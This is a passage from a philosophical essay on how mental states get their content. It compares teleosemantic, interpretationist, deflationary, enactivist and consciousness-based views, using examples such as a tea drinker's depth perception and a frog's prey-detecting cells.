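Most actions depend on several beliefs, so Papineau assigns contents to those beliefs together, like someone solving simultaneous equations. A belief that isn't about how to achieve something can help only by leading to one that is, so he also needs to explain inference. He proposes that our inferential mechanism has its own purpose, which is to produce true beliefs from true ones. The mechanism can have this purpose even though people often reason badly, just as hearts are for pumping blood even though some fail.

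Papineau's theory is closer to Lewis's than it looks, since on both theories a person's attitudes get their contents jointly from how they work together. But Papineau appeals to a history of selection, while Lewis and Williams appeal to principles of rationality. If Papineau's account succeeds, it explains in natural terms part of what Williams takes as given.

### Democracy and distant galaxies

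People cannot perceive democracy directly. Someone who thinks that a country is a democracy has usually read about its elections or heard other people discuss them, and has relied heavily on her other beliefs to reach that conclusion. Davies expected an account based on correlation and function to fail for beliefs, and a belief like this one seems a good test of that expectation.

Fodor held that how a symbol comes to respond to something makes no difference to what the symbol means. Theories, instruments and experts can all help it respond. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech, for example, can ask a botanist. On this view, a person's beliefs about elections keep her "democracy" symbol connected with democracies, but they aren't part of what it means. Two people with very different political theories can therefore share the concept of democracy.

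That answers the worry that beliefs about democracy must come before the concept of it, but it doesn't show that the concept is about democracy. Suppose someone gets all her knowledge of foreign governments from one newspaper. Her symbol responds to democracies only because the newspaper calls them democracies, and it would respond to a dictatorship if the newspaper called that a democracy. The reasoning that led to the conclusion that the disparity state is about offsets also implies that her symbol means whatever the newspaper calls a democracy. Fodor could reply that she would accept corrections from other sources, so the newspaper isn't her only possible route to democracies. But we then have to know which sources correct her and which mislead her, and that is hard to settle without assuming what her symbol means.

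Papineau faces a different problem, which is that no genes have spread because they gave people a belief that the Mets, a New York baseball team, will win the World Series, or a desire for a new iPhone. He replies that a new state can get a function from the older mechanism that produces it. If a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, the colour still has the function of matching the branch it is on, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches skin to background. A honeybee can also dance directions that no bee has danced before. Papineau doubts that anybody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before he wrote it down, but the thought has a function because a system for combining concepts produced it.

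The concepts also need functions. Papineau suggests that individual learning could select them, or that people could inherit them from their parents through teaching and imitation, with useful ones spreading. This is plausible for "table", because a child who is wrong about where the table is will drop her cup on the floor. It is less clear for "democracy". A student who uses the concept gets most of her feedback from teachers and friends, who reward her for agreeing with them. Her concept might then have the function of tracking what they call democracy. Perhaps the concept originally spread because it made people sensitive to something that mattered to them, such as whether they could remove a ruler without fighting. Papineau's account allows for such a history, but he claims only that histories like this could help explain content, and he doesn't give one for any political concept.

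A belief about a distant galaxy may never affect what anyone does. Papineau replies that his theory concerns what *would* happen if someone acted on the belief, whether or not anyone does. The belief that all one's actions will fail is harder to explain, because if it is true, no action based on it can succeed. He explains such beliefs through their components. The concepts of action and failure get their content from other beliefs that can guide action, and they keep that content when they appear in this one.

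This reply raises the bubble puzzle again, because a concept that stood for galaxies nearby and something else far away would have contributed just as much to every past success. So Papineau, like Chalmers's defender, has to say that a function involves the ordinary property rather than the mixed one. He also leaves open whether the theory works for moral and mathematical beliefs, whose truth doesn't obviously cause any action to succeed.

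### False beliefs and frustrated desires

Williams's examples of Sally's wall and Harry's desire for world peace were meant to show that a simple theory of function can't cover belief and desire. Williams calls the hope for a more sophisticated version "the teleosemanticist's bet". Papineau's version already seems sophisticated enough to handle Sally's case.

What happens to a wall tomorrow can't cause a belief today, but it can affect whether an action taken today succeeds. Suppose Sally plants a climbing rose because she wants it to cover the wall by summer. Her belief that the wall will stay up helps to satisfy this desire only if the wall does stay up, so that is what the belief is about. If the wall falls, the belief has failed to perform its function, although nothing in Sally has gone wrong. Such failures are common in biology. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though nearly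 all of them die without doing so.

The comparison with sperm is less helpful for Harry's desire for world peace. Some sperm did fertilise eggs, which is why there are sperm today, but no desire for world peace has ever produced world peace. So selection can't have favoured Harry's desire because it had that result. Papineau could say that the desire's function derives from the system that forms desires, as the chameleon's new colour gets its function from an older mechanism. But the chameleon's colour is for matching a branch that is already there, and world peace doesn't exist. The function would have to come from Harry's concepts of peace and the world, which have helped him to get other things he wanted, such as a peaceful evening at home. The reply therefore depends on Papineau's account of concepts, and it faces the same difficulty as the one about democracy.

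Some beliefs also seem to do their job *because* they are false. Suppose natural selection disposed people to believe before a battle that they wouldn't be hurt, so that they wouldn't flinch. On a crude teleosemantic theory, this belief would be true in many cases where the believer does get hurt. Papineau replies that the belief has both the normal function of beliefs, which is to help satisfy desires, and a special function of preventing flinching. He imagines a coward who cares above all about staying unhurt. If someone persuades the coward that he is safe, he will fight, but he will get what he wants only if the belief is true. Papineau holds that only the normal function determines the belief's content, because we mention the content of beliefs mainly to explain how people get what they want.

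### Dennett's teams of simpler agents

Dennett extends his account of the whole person to its parts. Taking what he calls the intentional stance toward something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as saying that the success of the stance is "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". So nothing rules out taking the stance toward part of a person.

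Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, quote Dennett's description from the 1970s of how an AI programmer breaks down a task that calls for intelligence, such as understanding questions in English. The programmer first divides the task among a committee of imaginary agents, or homunculi, who evaluate, remember and supervise. She then replaces each agent with a team of less clever ones. She repeats this until the agents need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, at which point a machine can replace them.

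We could break down the tea drinker's depth perception in a similar way, with many simplifications:

1. Her visual system judges how far away the cup is.
2. Inside it, one agent works out which spot in the left eye's image matches which spot in the right eye's. Another measures the offset between them, and another converts the offset into a depth.
3. The agent that finds matches is really a team of comparers. Each comparer looks at one pair of spots and reports whether they are equally bright.
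4. A comparer subtracts one brightness from the other and sends a signal if the result is close to zero.

Critics had charged that explanations like this never end. If a little man in the head sees the cup by looking at pictures of it, he needs a smaller man inside him to look at *his* pictures. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, credits the name "homunculus fallacy" to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Dennett's requirement that the agents get less clever at each step prevents the regress. In the depth example, the comparers have no knowledge of depth, and the subtraction needs no intelligence. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the parts' abilities are also supposed to differ from the ability they explain.

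Dennett later reconsidered the committee, saying in *Competition in the brain* (2008) that he had changed his mind about how to get rid of the little man. By 2017 he thought neurons were more enterprising than the obedient clerks he had imagined, and he looked for mindless machinery inside them, in parts such as motor proteins. Gessell and De Brigard point out that neurons influence one another in many ways besides firing or not firing, for example by releasing chemicals that affect whole networks. If we have to describe neurons as agents too, they argue, the agents we find by working up from neurons may not match the ones we find by working down from persons. The regress still ends, but at a lower level, and it becomes less certain that the agents in a psychologist's diagram correspond to anything in the brain.

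A separate objection is that this way of talking makes no sense. In 2003 the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that only whole animals see, believe or decide, just as water is wet but its atoms aren't. They called the mistake of saying that brains do these things the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. As Balderas Rosas notes, Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to apply psychological words to the brain in an extended or figurative sense. Dennett comes close to accepting this when he replies that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of our abilities.

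This reply answers the charge, but it seems to weaken the claim that one account covers both levels. If a comparer only quasi-believes that two spots match, perhaps it only quasi-represents them as matching. Dennett can say that the difference is one of degree, just as a warm bath and a boiling kettle differ in temperature. But then he has to say what the parts have less of than the whole mind.

Figdor gives a bolder answer, which is that parts can have the very same abilities as wholes. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody thinks that physicists have committed a fallacy. We know that both rotate because the same equations apply to both. She thinks that mathematical models are starting to do this for psychology. One of her examples is a model of learning that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto based on data about how animals learn. Other researchers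 later used it to simulate patterns of neural activity. In its standard form, a learner changes its predictions in proportion to an error:

error = reward received + discounted prediction of later reward − previous prediction.

If a dog expects 5 units of reward, gets 3 and then expects no more, the error is −2. A group of neurons can follow the same rule, which is good evidence that something in the dog works the way the whole dog does. But the equation describes only how the quantities change. We still need a theory of content to say that the neurons' activity is a prediction *of reward*, and not just a quantity that rises and falls in the right way.

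### Do the simplest agents have content?

We can predict everything the comparer does from the subtraction, so it adds nothing to say that the comparer wants to find matches and believes that it has found one. Dennett agrees that thinking of the parts as agents hardly helps any more at this level. In *Intuition Pumps* (2013) he compares interpreting a brain structure to adding a comment to a few lines of code, which would run the same way without it. A good comment is "an illuminating label, not a translation" of something written in the brain's own language.

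Hornsby's complaint was that if the same method gives content to persons, their beliefs may also be no more than illuminating labels. Dennett doesn't accept this. According to Balderas Rosas, he holds that beliefs are objective phenomena that we can recognise only by taking the intentional stance. He could say the same about the parts. The depth system would then have content because we would miss a real pattern if we described it only as machinery, while the comparer would have little or no content because it has hardly any such pattern.

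Even so, interpretation becomes less helpful as the agents get simpler. We could rule out mad interpretations of Sally because she had evidence and many other attitudes for them to fit. An interpreter of the comparer has almost nothing to go on, and could say that it believes the spots match and wants to report matches, or that it believes they differ and wants to mislead its colleagues. The obvious way to choose is to ask what the comparer is *for*. Dennett does this by combining the intentional stance with a design stance, from which we assume that each part is well suited to some task. But then function, not rationality, settles the content of the simplest parts, which looks more like a two-tier account than a univocal one.

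Papineau also thinks that the intentional stance leaves something out at the level of the whole person. On his reading of Dennett, when we use everyday psychology we are saying only that people act in ways that suit their needs and surroundings, whatever goes on inside them. Papineau replies that an insect's behaviour suits its needs too, but the insect can't work out that it could get chocolate at the new shop round the corner. And a creature that cared only about leaving descendants would give up chocolate once it learned that chocolate didn't help, but we don't. So when we explain people by their beliefs and desires, we are making claims about how their minds work. If that is right, whether someone has beliefs can't depend only on how well we can predict her behaviour by taking the stance.

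### A mind without levels

Rupert thinks philosophers should stop dividing the mind into personal and subpersonal levels. He lists twelve features that they have taken as marks of the personal level, including being conscious, belonging to the whole organism, giving reasons for action and answering to norms. He accepts that some states may have these features and others may not, but he denies that this would show that the mind has two levels, just as the different properties of statues and train cars don't show that reality has a statue level and a train-car level.

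Rupert looks instead at how cognitive scientists explain behaviour. They collect data, such as how quickly people respond and how often they make mistakes, and look for the model that fits best. He argues that the best models are often mixed, with states from both sides of the supposed divide contributing to the same behaviour. For example, a model of the tea drinker's reach might include how much she wants tea, where she remembers putting the cup, the offset between her retinal images and a habit of reaching with her right hand. Researchers could estimate how much each of these affects the movement without sorting them into levels.

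Rupert doesn't deny that people have beliefs, and he thinks beliefs, desires and conscious states may well appear in the best models, alongside everything else. He objects when philosophers dismiss a scientific finding because it concerns the subpersonal level while the question concerns persons. Hornsby would reply that she isn't competing with the scientists, since explaining why someone had reason to reach for a cup is a different task from predicting that person's reaction time. Rupert's argument has force only for people who think a distinction must be justified by its role in science, but that includes most philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of content.

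If Rupert is right, there are no two levels to join, but content could still have two sources. Solids and gases, in another of his comparisons, behave differently without belonging to different levels of nature. Similarly, function might give the retinal state its content while interpretation gives the memory its content, even though both states appear in one model. Someone who held this view would still have to explain how the two states work together. Suppose the tea drinker remembers the cup as 40 centimetres away, her visual system represents it as 50 centimetres away, and her brain gives them equal weight and aims at 45. Averaging the two distances explains where her hand goes only if both states represent distance in the same sense.

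## Views that deny the parts content of their own

We can also explain the tea drinker's reach without saying that anything in her brain represents distance. Her brain averages two quantities that both increase with the cup's distance, and the average controls how far her hand travels. If that explanation is complete, the parts of her mind may not need content. McDowell called their content "as if" because he thought only whole animals deal with an environment. Frances Egan reaches a similar conclusion from the way scientists explain vision.

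### A function and a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan discusses a filter that the vision scientist David Marr described in 1982. The filter blurs the pattern of light on the retina, then calculates how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing at each point. Mathematicians call this operation the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, uses one row of eight points and takes two steps. First replace each brightness with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Then, for each blurred value, add its two neighbours and subtract twice the value itself. (Assume that the brightness stays the same beyond both ends of the row.)

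| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Blurred | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The output switches from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. Marr used these changes of sign, or zero-crossings, to find edges.

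The arithmetic can be described without mentioning edges, or even light. If the first row gave the loudness of a sound at eight moments, the same steps would find the moment when it got louder, and Egan thinks that hearing may well use a filter like this one. To explain how the filter helps us see, a theory has to add facts about our surroundings, such as the fact that sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales of blurring usually come from physical boundaries. These facts, together with the function, the steps that compute it and the neurons that carry out those steps, make up what Egan calls the theory proper. A scientist who then says that a zero-crossing represents an edge is adding an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics with vision, the ability she set out to explain.

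The gloss can change while the mechanism stays the same. Egan imagines Visua, a device that computes depth from retinal disparity. On Earth, its states vary with edges. On a planet where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there see their surroundings. A textbook for both planets could say that the device represents "edgedows", which include edges and shadows. Readers on Earth would find this book less useful, but no less accurate. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan treats the frog the same way, so whether its signal is about flies or small dark moving things depends on what the scientist wants to explain.

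Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, applies this approach to the whole mind. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, and that we always attribute content, including the content of beliefs, for some purpose. Egan compares attributing a belief to stating a temperature, as Orlandi (2026) describes in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*. When we say that a bath is at 40 degrees, we use a number to pick out a physical property of the water, without supposing that the water stands in some deep relation to the number 40. Similarly, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes inside that person, and we needn't suppose that anything inside them means that it is raining.

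This nearly removes the two-tier problem, because nobody has to join two kinds of content if both are ways of describing causes. But whoever does the describing has purposes, and those seem to have content too. Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* quotes a passage from the book in which Egan says that science can explain how a creature's activity is directed at things around it. This directedness has no conditions of correctness until a gloss supplies them. If the scientist's own thoughts about edges also need a gloss, we can ask who supplies that one. Egan could answer that glossing is a causal process, but then it is hard to see how the process gives anything conditions of correctness. So the problem seems to arise again for the person who writes the gloss.

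### Can a gloss explain success?

Shea believes in subpersonal content because it explains why behaviour succeeds or fails, which a gloss that scientists add for convenience doesn't seem to do. Egan agrees that the gloss can't explain this, but says that the theory proper already does. Given how light behaves on Earth, the filter's output changes sign at edges, so an animal steering by it doesn't bump into things.

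Shea replies that such correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. He takes the standard of success from the history that stabilised the behaviour, whereas Egan takes it from the ability we set out to explain. We begin by describing the animal as able to see what is around it, and say the filter has misrepresented something when its usual computation doesn't help the animal to see.

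Egan could add this history to the theory proper, since it consists of causal facts. But Shea thinks having content consists in those facts combined with the right correlations, so she would be adding what he calls content. They would still disagree about whether the facts single out one content. Shea thinks they mostly do, since food and not shadow reinforced the pond animal's habit, whatever anyone wants to explain. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as whether a frog's signal is about flies or about nutritious flying objects. Orlandi adds that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing. The unclear cases may show that we choose between a few close candidates according to our interests, but Egan gives our interests a much larger role than that.

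Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a case in which scientists seem to need content to tell two kinds of state apart. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported two types of face cell in macaques. Each cell multiplies 50 measurements of a face by its own 50 weights and adds the results. One type responds mainly to shape, such as the position of the nose relative to the eyes, and the other mainly to appearance, such as skin texture. Heemskerk argues that the two types compute the same function but differ in content. Counting different weights as different functions would still distinguish the cells by the features they respond to, since that is what the weights record.

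Egan has answered a similar criticism from Mace and Roskies. Their paper *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* argues that scientists can't even identify the vehicles in a brain without provisionally giving them contents, because they look for activity that correlates with something, such as an edge or a cue. Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that these correlations belong to the theory proper, and that they help to determine content but aren't content themselves. She could say the same about the face cells. They show that a theory of vision has to mention the world outside the head, which she has always accepted.

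Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a harder problem for Egan. Suppose an electrical gate gives a high voltage whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "or". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "and", because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir describes two robot arms that contain this gate, where we would explain one arm's movement by "or" and the other's by "and". He thinks that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on one side of the arm, settles which function the gate computes. If so, Egan can't start with the function and add content afterwards. She could try to use other facts about the arm's surroundings to settle the function, as some philosophers of computation do, but Shagrir says she has yet to give her view of such cases.

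### Several contents for one state

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, also think that scientists' interests help to fix what neural states represent. Their argument is that neuroscientists routinely give a single state several contents at once. This happens because researchers increasingly study the joint activity of many neurons. Suppose that the firing rates of two neurons depend on two features of the world, X and Y:

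n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If the first neuron fires at a rate of 4, X and Y could be 6 and 2, or 8 and 0. But if the second neuron fires at 2, adding the rates gives X = 6 and subtracting them gives Y = 2. The pair of neurons keeps track of both features, although neither neuron alone keeps track of either.

Their main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Two macaques watched flashing red and green dots, some of which drifted left or right together. A cue told the monkey whether to report the direction or the more common colour. Most of the neurons the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of features. But the researchers could use the whole population's activity to work out direction and colour separately, including whichever one the monkey was supposed to ignore.

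Hacohen and Vishne argue that natural facts can't give one state two contents. They think representation is exclusive, like marriage, because a state that represents red is wrong whenever it occurs without anything red. Someone can have two legal spouses only relative to the laws of two countries. Similarly, they say, a state can have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two biological functions. The state might naturally have both functions, but it has them together, and it takes a researcher to consider one and ignore the other.

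One reply uses Hacohen and Vishne's own comparison, in which each marriage is valid under its country's law even when nobody is thinking about that country. If one process in the monkey's brain used the population's activity to respond to colour, and another used it to respond to direction, each use could give the activity a content without anyone's attention. Hacohen and Vishne would say that this is like merging the two countries, which would invalidate both marriages. But the two uses don't conflict, and they allow that a population can be wrong about one feature and right about another. Their conclusion is more plausible for information that the brain doesn't use. Heemskerk cites evidence that researchers can decode information from brain activity that doesn't affect an animal's behaviour, and contents based on that information may well depend on the researchers.

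Hacohen and Vishne limit their claim to the representations that neuroscientists posit. They leave open whether thoughts have content of their own. If they do, the researchers' thoughts can give the neural states their contents without a regress. A naturalist then needs no separate account of the parts' content, but still has to explain how thoughts get theirs.

### Directedness without truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that much of what animals and people do involves no content. Their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism* poses what they call the hard problem of content. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but they can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that having a biological function doesn't provide content either. A heart that stops has failed at its function, but it isn't false. Similarly, a frog's snap is directed at its prey and can miss without being false.

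Hutto and Myin also argue that natural selection doesn't distinguish between descriptions of the same thing. If every small dark speck near a frog's ancestors was a fly, and every fly was a small dark speck, catching one was catching the other. But the claim that something is a fly differs from the claim that it is a small dark speck, so the function of a frog's signal doesn't determine which of these contents it would have. In their view, mental states that can be true or false begin with public practices in which people make claims, challenge one another and work out who is right, and children come to have such states by joining in.

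On this view, the disparity state is at most directed at depth, so it has no content to connect with the content of belief. This removes the two-tier problem in its original form but raises a new one, which is to explain how creatures whose states were neither true nor false developed practices of saying true and false things.

In 2015 Marcin Miłkowski replied in *The Hard Problem of Content: Solved (Long Ago)* that naturalistic theories of content had already solved the problem without relying on covariation alone. He also accused Hutto and Myin of a double standard, arguing that if they applied the same test to language as to simple minds, they would have to attribute content to both or to neither. Hutto and Myin can answer that public practices introduce norms that biology lacks, since speakers hold one another to what they have said.

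A supporter of teleosemantics can also reject the comparison with the heart. When a beaver slaps its tail and there is no danger, the slap fails because the world isn't in the condition that made slaps useful in the past, even though nothing in any beaver has broken down. A condition that the world can meet or fail to meet looks very much like a truth condition. Hutto and Myin could still object that this condition doesn't distinguish danger from whatever always came with it. Shea accepts contents as coarse as this. The dispute is therefore largely about how finely a state must distinguish between descriptions before it counts as having content.

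Egan thinks that Hutto and Myin overlook the option of keeping content but confining it to the gloss. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues against her that if talk of mental representations is only convenient labelling, we lose the main reason for positing them and should accept that some cognition has no content.

### Consciousness as the source

In 1990 John Searle argued that an unconscious state has genuine content only if it could become conscious. He called this the connection principle. He began with the fact that we think of things in some ways and not in others. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although the same glass would satisfy both desires. Searle argued that nothing about her neurons or movements determines which she wants, and that what she wants depends on how things seem to her when she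 consciously thinks about the drink.

A sleeping person still has beliefs, for instance that Lima is the capital of Peru. If nothing in her mind is conscious at the time, there is only a state of her brain. Searle concluded that this state is a belief about Lima only because it can cause conscious thoughts about Lima, just as bleach in a bottle is still bleach because of what it can do to clothes.

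The disparity state fails this test, so for Searle it is just a neural process that helps cause the tea drinker's experience of depth. His reason doesn't depend on the priority of belief and desire, since an unconscious belief has to pass the same test. On his view, a machine whose states played all the roles of beliefs and desires would have no genuine content if those states could never be conscious. Searle leaves only one source of content, so he doesn't have to explain how two tiers of content are related. But a naturalist still has to explain why conscious experiences are about anything, and Searle doesn't reduce this to causes or functions.

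Searle's principle depends on what "could become conscious" means. A surgeon might one day connect the tea drinker's disparity state to the rest of her brain so that it caused conscious thoughts about retinal offsets. If that possibility is enough, the state already has content. If only her present wiring counts, a belief that brain damage has cut off from consciousness has lost its content, even if it still guides what she does. Searle replied that damage and repression merely block states that are the right kind to be conscious, whereas states like the disparity state are the wrong kind. He then has to explain what makes a state the right kind. If it is the right kind because it already has genuine content, we can't use the principle to determine which states have content.

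Terence Horgan and George Graham also treat consciousness as the source of content, but they still attribute content to the visual system. In their proposal, which Egan discusses, conscious states have their contents by nature. We hold these fixed and assign contents to a person's other states in whatever way makes the whole set most coherent. Horgan and Graham are fairly optimistic that only one assignment will meet this standard. The disparity state would then get its content from conscious states, but the two-tier problem would return, with rational coherence as the proposed link between the tiers.

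Egan objects that scientists don't assign contents in this way. The psychologist Randy Gallistel studied how a Tunisian desert ant finds its way and when it goes wrong, and concluded that the ant represents its own position. Whether ants are conscious played no part in his theory. Horgan and Graham make their claim only about human beings, but Egan replies that other animals probably share many of the mechanisms behind human perception and movement. In *Explaining Representation*, Egan also denies that unconscious states must have content essentially for the conscious experiences they produce to have content. Searle could accept this, but he would have to add that the ant's record of its position isn't really about where the ant is unless that record could become conscious, even if it reliably guides the ant home.

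## Whether a part's content depends on the whole's attitudes or only on its needs and history

A desert ant needs a record of its position to get back to its nest. If a physiologist kept the cells that hold this record alive in a dish, they might go on firing as before, but no ant would get lost if they fired wrongly, and it would be hard to say what counted as firing wrongly. The firing seems to be about a position only because it helps a whole ant. But nothing in the example depends on what the ant believes or wants, so it does not clearly support the whole-first view.

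*System dependence* is the claim that a part's content depends on the whole system it belongs to, including what the system needs, what it does and how it came to do it. *Attitude dependence* is the claim that a part's content depends on the whole's beliefs and desires. Attitude dependence implies system dependence, because a creature's beliefs and desires are facts about the whole creature, but system dependence doesn't imply attitude dependence. What a heart is for depends on the body whose blood it pumps, and this is as true of an oyster's heart as of a person's, whether or not oysters have beliefs.

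The whole-first view is a form of attitude dependence. A parts-first theorist rejects attitude dependence but can accept system dependence, since the parts-first view doesn't require that a part would keep its content if it were removed and kept in a dish. McDowell's point that only the whole frog lives in an environment is a good reason to think that the frog's way of life has something to do with what its eye's signals are about. A parts-first theorist can agree with that, so the point does not establish the whole-first view.

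### Whose success counts

A part could have content independently of the whole if it had task functions of its own. Shea thinks this happens, but not often. An outcome is a part's own task function only if selection, learning or survival has acted on that part as such. The immune system may qualify, because it produces many variants of its defences and keeps the ones that work. A single cell may also qualify, if it has several ways of detecting that the body is under stress and something like learning has shaped its response. Hormonal signalling probably doesn't qualify, because it persists by helping the whole animal.

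Shea says the same about the brain. Brains constantly strengthen some connections and lose others, but these changes are part of how the whole animal learns. When the tea drinker was a small child and misjudged the distance to a cup, she went without her drink, and her visual system improved because of what happened to her. The standard of success comes from the whole child, although the state that meets or falls short of it is in her visual system.

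The contents of different parts can also depend on one another. In an experiment by Mante and colleagues, a monkey reported either the colour or the direction of moving dots, depending on a cue. Shea points out that the brain state for colour could mean that most of the dots are red, or that red is the denser colour on the screen. The state that registers the cue could mean that the reward depends on the majority of the dots, or that it depends on density. We can explain the monkey's success by using "majority" for both states or "density" for both, but not by mixing them. Similarly, an interpreter has to assign a person's beliefs and desires together. In the monkey's case, though, the states should jointly explain how it gets its reward, and it doesn't have to be rational for that.

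Tyler Burge defends a kind of system dependence for perception. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014), he singles out the causal relations by which a whole individual fulfils functions such as eating. An animal can succeed or fail at eating without representing anything, so these functions come before representation. But Burge thinks they help set the framework that determines what the animal's perceptions are about. A pattern of light on the retina could come from many arrangements of objects. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's 2010 book, *Origins of Objectivity*, vision scientists narrow these down by favouring whatever matters to the animal when it eats, navigates, mates or escapes danger.

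Burge accuses Davidson, among others, of making perception too intellectual by requiring abilities that young children and animals lack. He also thinks some states in the visual system represent nothing. He reserves representation for systems with perceptual constancies, such as the ability to see a cup as the same size at arm's length and across a room. A state that only registers the offset between two retinal images doesn't seem to pass this test. The perception of the cup's depth does, but Burge counts that perception as a state of the whole individual, even though her visual system produces it. So on his view content may well start with the whole individual, who need not have any beliefs.

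Burge doesn't think biological function is enough for content, however. A predator detector that goes off too often might make an animal fitter by giving it exercise. Its false alarms would then be errors that did the animal good, which suggests to Burge that accuracy and biological success are different standards. The philosopher Agustín Vicente finds Burge's arguments for separating them unconvincing. Papineau could reply as he did about the soldier who fights better because he wrongly thinks he is safe. The detector may have the functions of exercising the animal and helping it escape, and only the second would matter to what its signals mean.

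In a 2012 paper on information in the brain, Rosa Cao asked which units in a brain could count as receivers of signals. Theories like Millikan's need an answer because they base a signal's content on whatever uses it. Cao argued that a receiver must be able to gain something from its environment by acting on the signal, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A beaver that hears a tail slap can dive or stay where it is, and diving may save its life. A neuron has much less flexibility, and it can't seek out rewards in its environment. Cao concluded that signals between single neurons have at most a weak kind of content, and that representing the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. In 2014 she asked whether synapses, or brain cells other than neurons, were better candidates than neurons for the brain's basic senders and receivers.

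Cao's argument supports system dependence, because the ability to act and benefit makes the organism a good receiver, and a beaver can act and benefit without a system of beliefs. The argument threatens the idea that each neuron passes the next one a message about the world. It threatens Shea's theory less, because that theory doesn't require each signal to have its own receiver. Shea can agree that the animal, rather than its parts, gains or loses, and still assign contents to the parts, because we often need to know which part went wrong, as with the faulty register in his charging machine.

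### What the frog's signal could mean

The frog that snaps at passing specks is the standard test of how far a creature's needs and history can determine the content of its parts. In Shea's simplified version, each cell in an array in the frog's eye makes the tongue dart to a particular place, such as up and to the left, and the cells inhibit one another so that only one fires at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this cell fires 100 times in a summer. On 75 of these occasions there is a nourishing fly at that place. On 3 there is a fly so full of parasites that eating it does the frog no good, and on 2 there is an edible beetle. On 18 there is a speck of dirt, and on 2 there is nothing.

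| What the signal might mean | Times it is true | What this content helps to explain |
|---|---:|---|
| A small dark moving thing is there | 98 | How the frog picks out its targets, and why it snaps at dirt |
| A fly is there | 78 | Why the snap usually gets the frog a meal, and why snapping at dirt is a mistake |
| Food is there | 77 | Why natural selection favoured snapping |
| Something is there that will help the frog reproduce | At most 77 | Nothing new, because it only restates that snapping was useful |

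Fodor argued, as Hutto and Myin did later, that natural selection can't favor one of the first two contents over the other if they nearly always went together in the frog's past. But selection is a causal process, and Shea replies that a cause doesn't become irrelevant just because something else always accompanied it. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a paper he published in 1998, adds that Fodor's reasoning would prove too much. If biologists couldn't tell relevant properties from irrelevant ones, any accidental feature present whenever snapping benefited the frog would be an equally good candidate for the content.

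Shea chooses between "fly" and "food" by considering how the frog catches other kinds of prey, which it does by different means. If we said that all the signals involved meant "food", we would lose the differences that explain how the frog catches each kind. So what this signal means depends partly on what other mechanisms the frog has, which is another case of system dependence. Similarly, it is better to say that the cell represents a fly *up and to the left* than a fly somewhere nearby, because each cell sends the tongue to a different place.

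Shea still can't separate "fly" from "flying nutritious object", but he doesn't think he should have to for a mechanism this simple. In the table, "fly" and "food" differ in truth value on only 5 of 100 occasions.

Shea objects that Neander's proposed content, "small dark moving thing", can't explain why things would go badly for a frog in a place full of drifting dirt, because its signals would nearly all be accurate there. He thinks Neander has answered a different question. The scientists who study prey capture in toads want to know how a toad keeps track of its prey. We can ask that only if what an animal represents can differ from the cues it uses.

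In one of Shea's own cases, a frog has a cell that responds to patches of light on the ground, where insects tend to land a moment later. The insect hasn't arrived yet, so it doesn't cause the signal. But the correlation with insects explains how the frog gets fed, so on Shea's theory the signal is about an insect. Neander could say that the frog sees only a patch of light and that the connection with insects belongs in an explanation of why it snaps. Neither of them needs to attribute beliefs or desires to the frog.

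### Does determinate content need desires?

In 1998 Papineau argued that the frog's signal has no determinate content because the frog has no desires. This is the closest a supporter of teleosemantics has come to saying that a part's content depends on the whole's attitudes.

His argument starts from a chain of effects, which he illustrates with an example from Neander. A mountain antelope has a trait that changes its haemoglobin. This increases the oxygen that the antelope takes in, which lets it live higher up, where there is more food, and so it has more young. Selection favoured the trait because it did all of these things, so all of them are its functions. The frog's signal has a similar chain of functions. Millikan stops at food, but food that gives the frog an allergic reaction or makes it sterile is no use to it. By the same reasoning, the signal could mean that something healthy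 is there, or something that will help the frog to reproduce.

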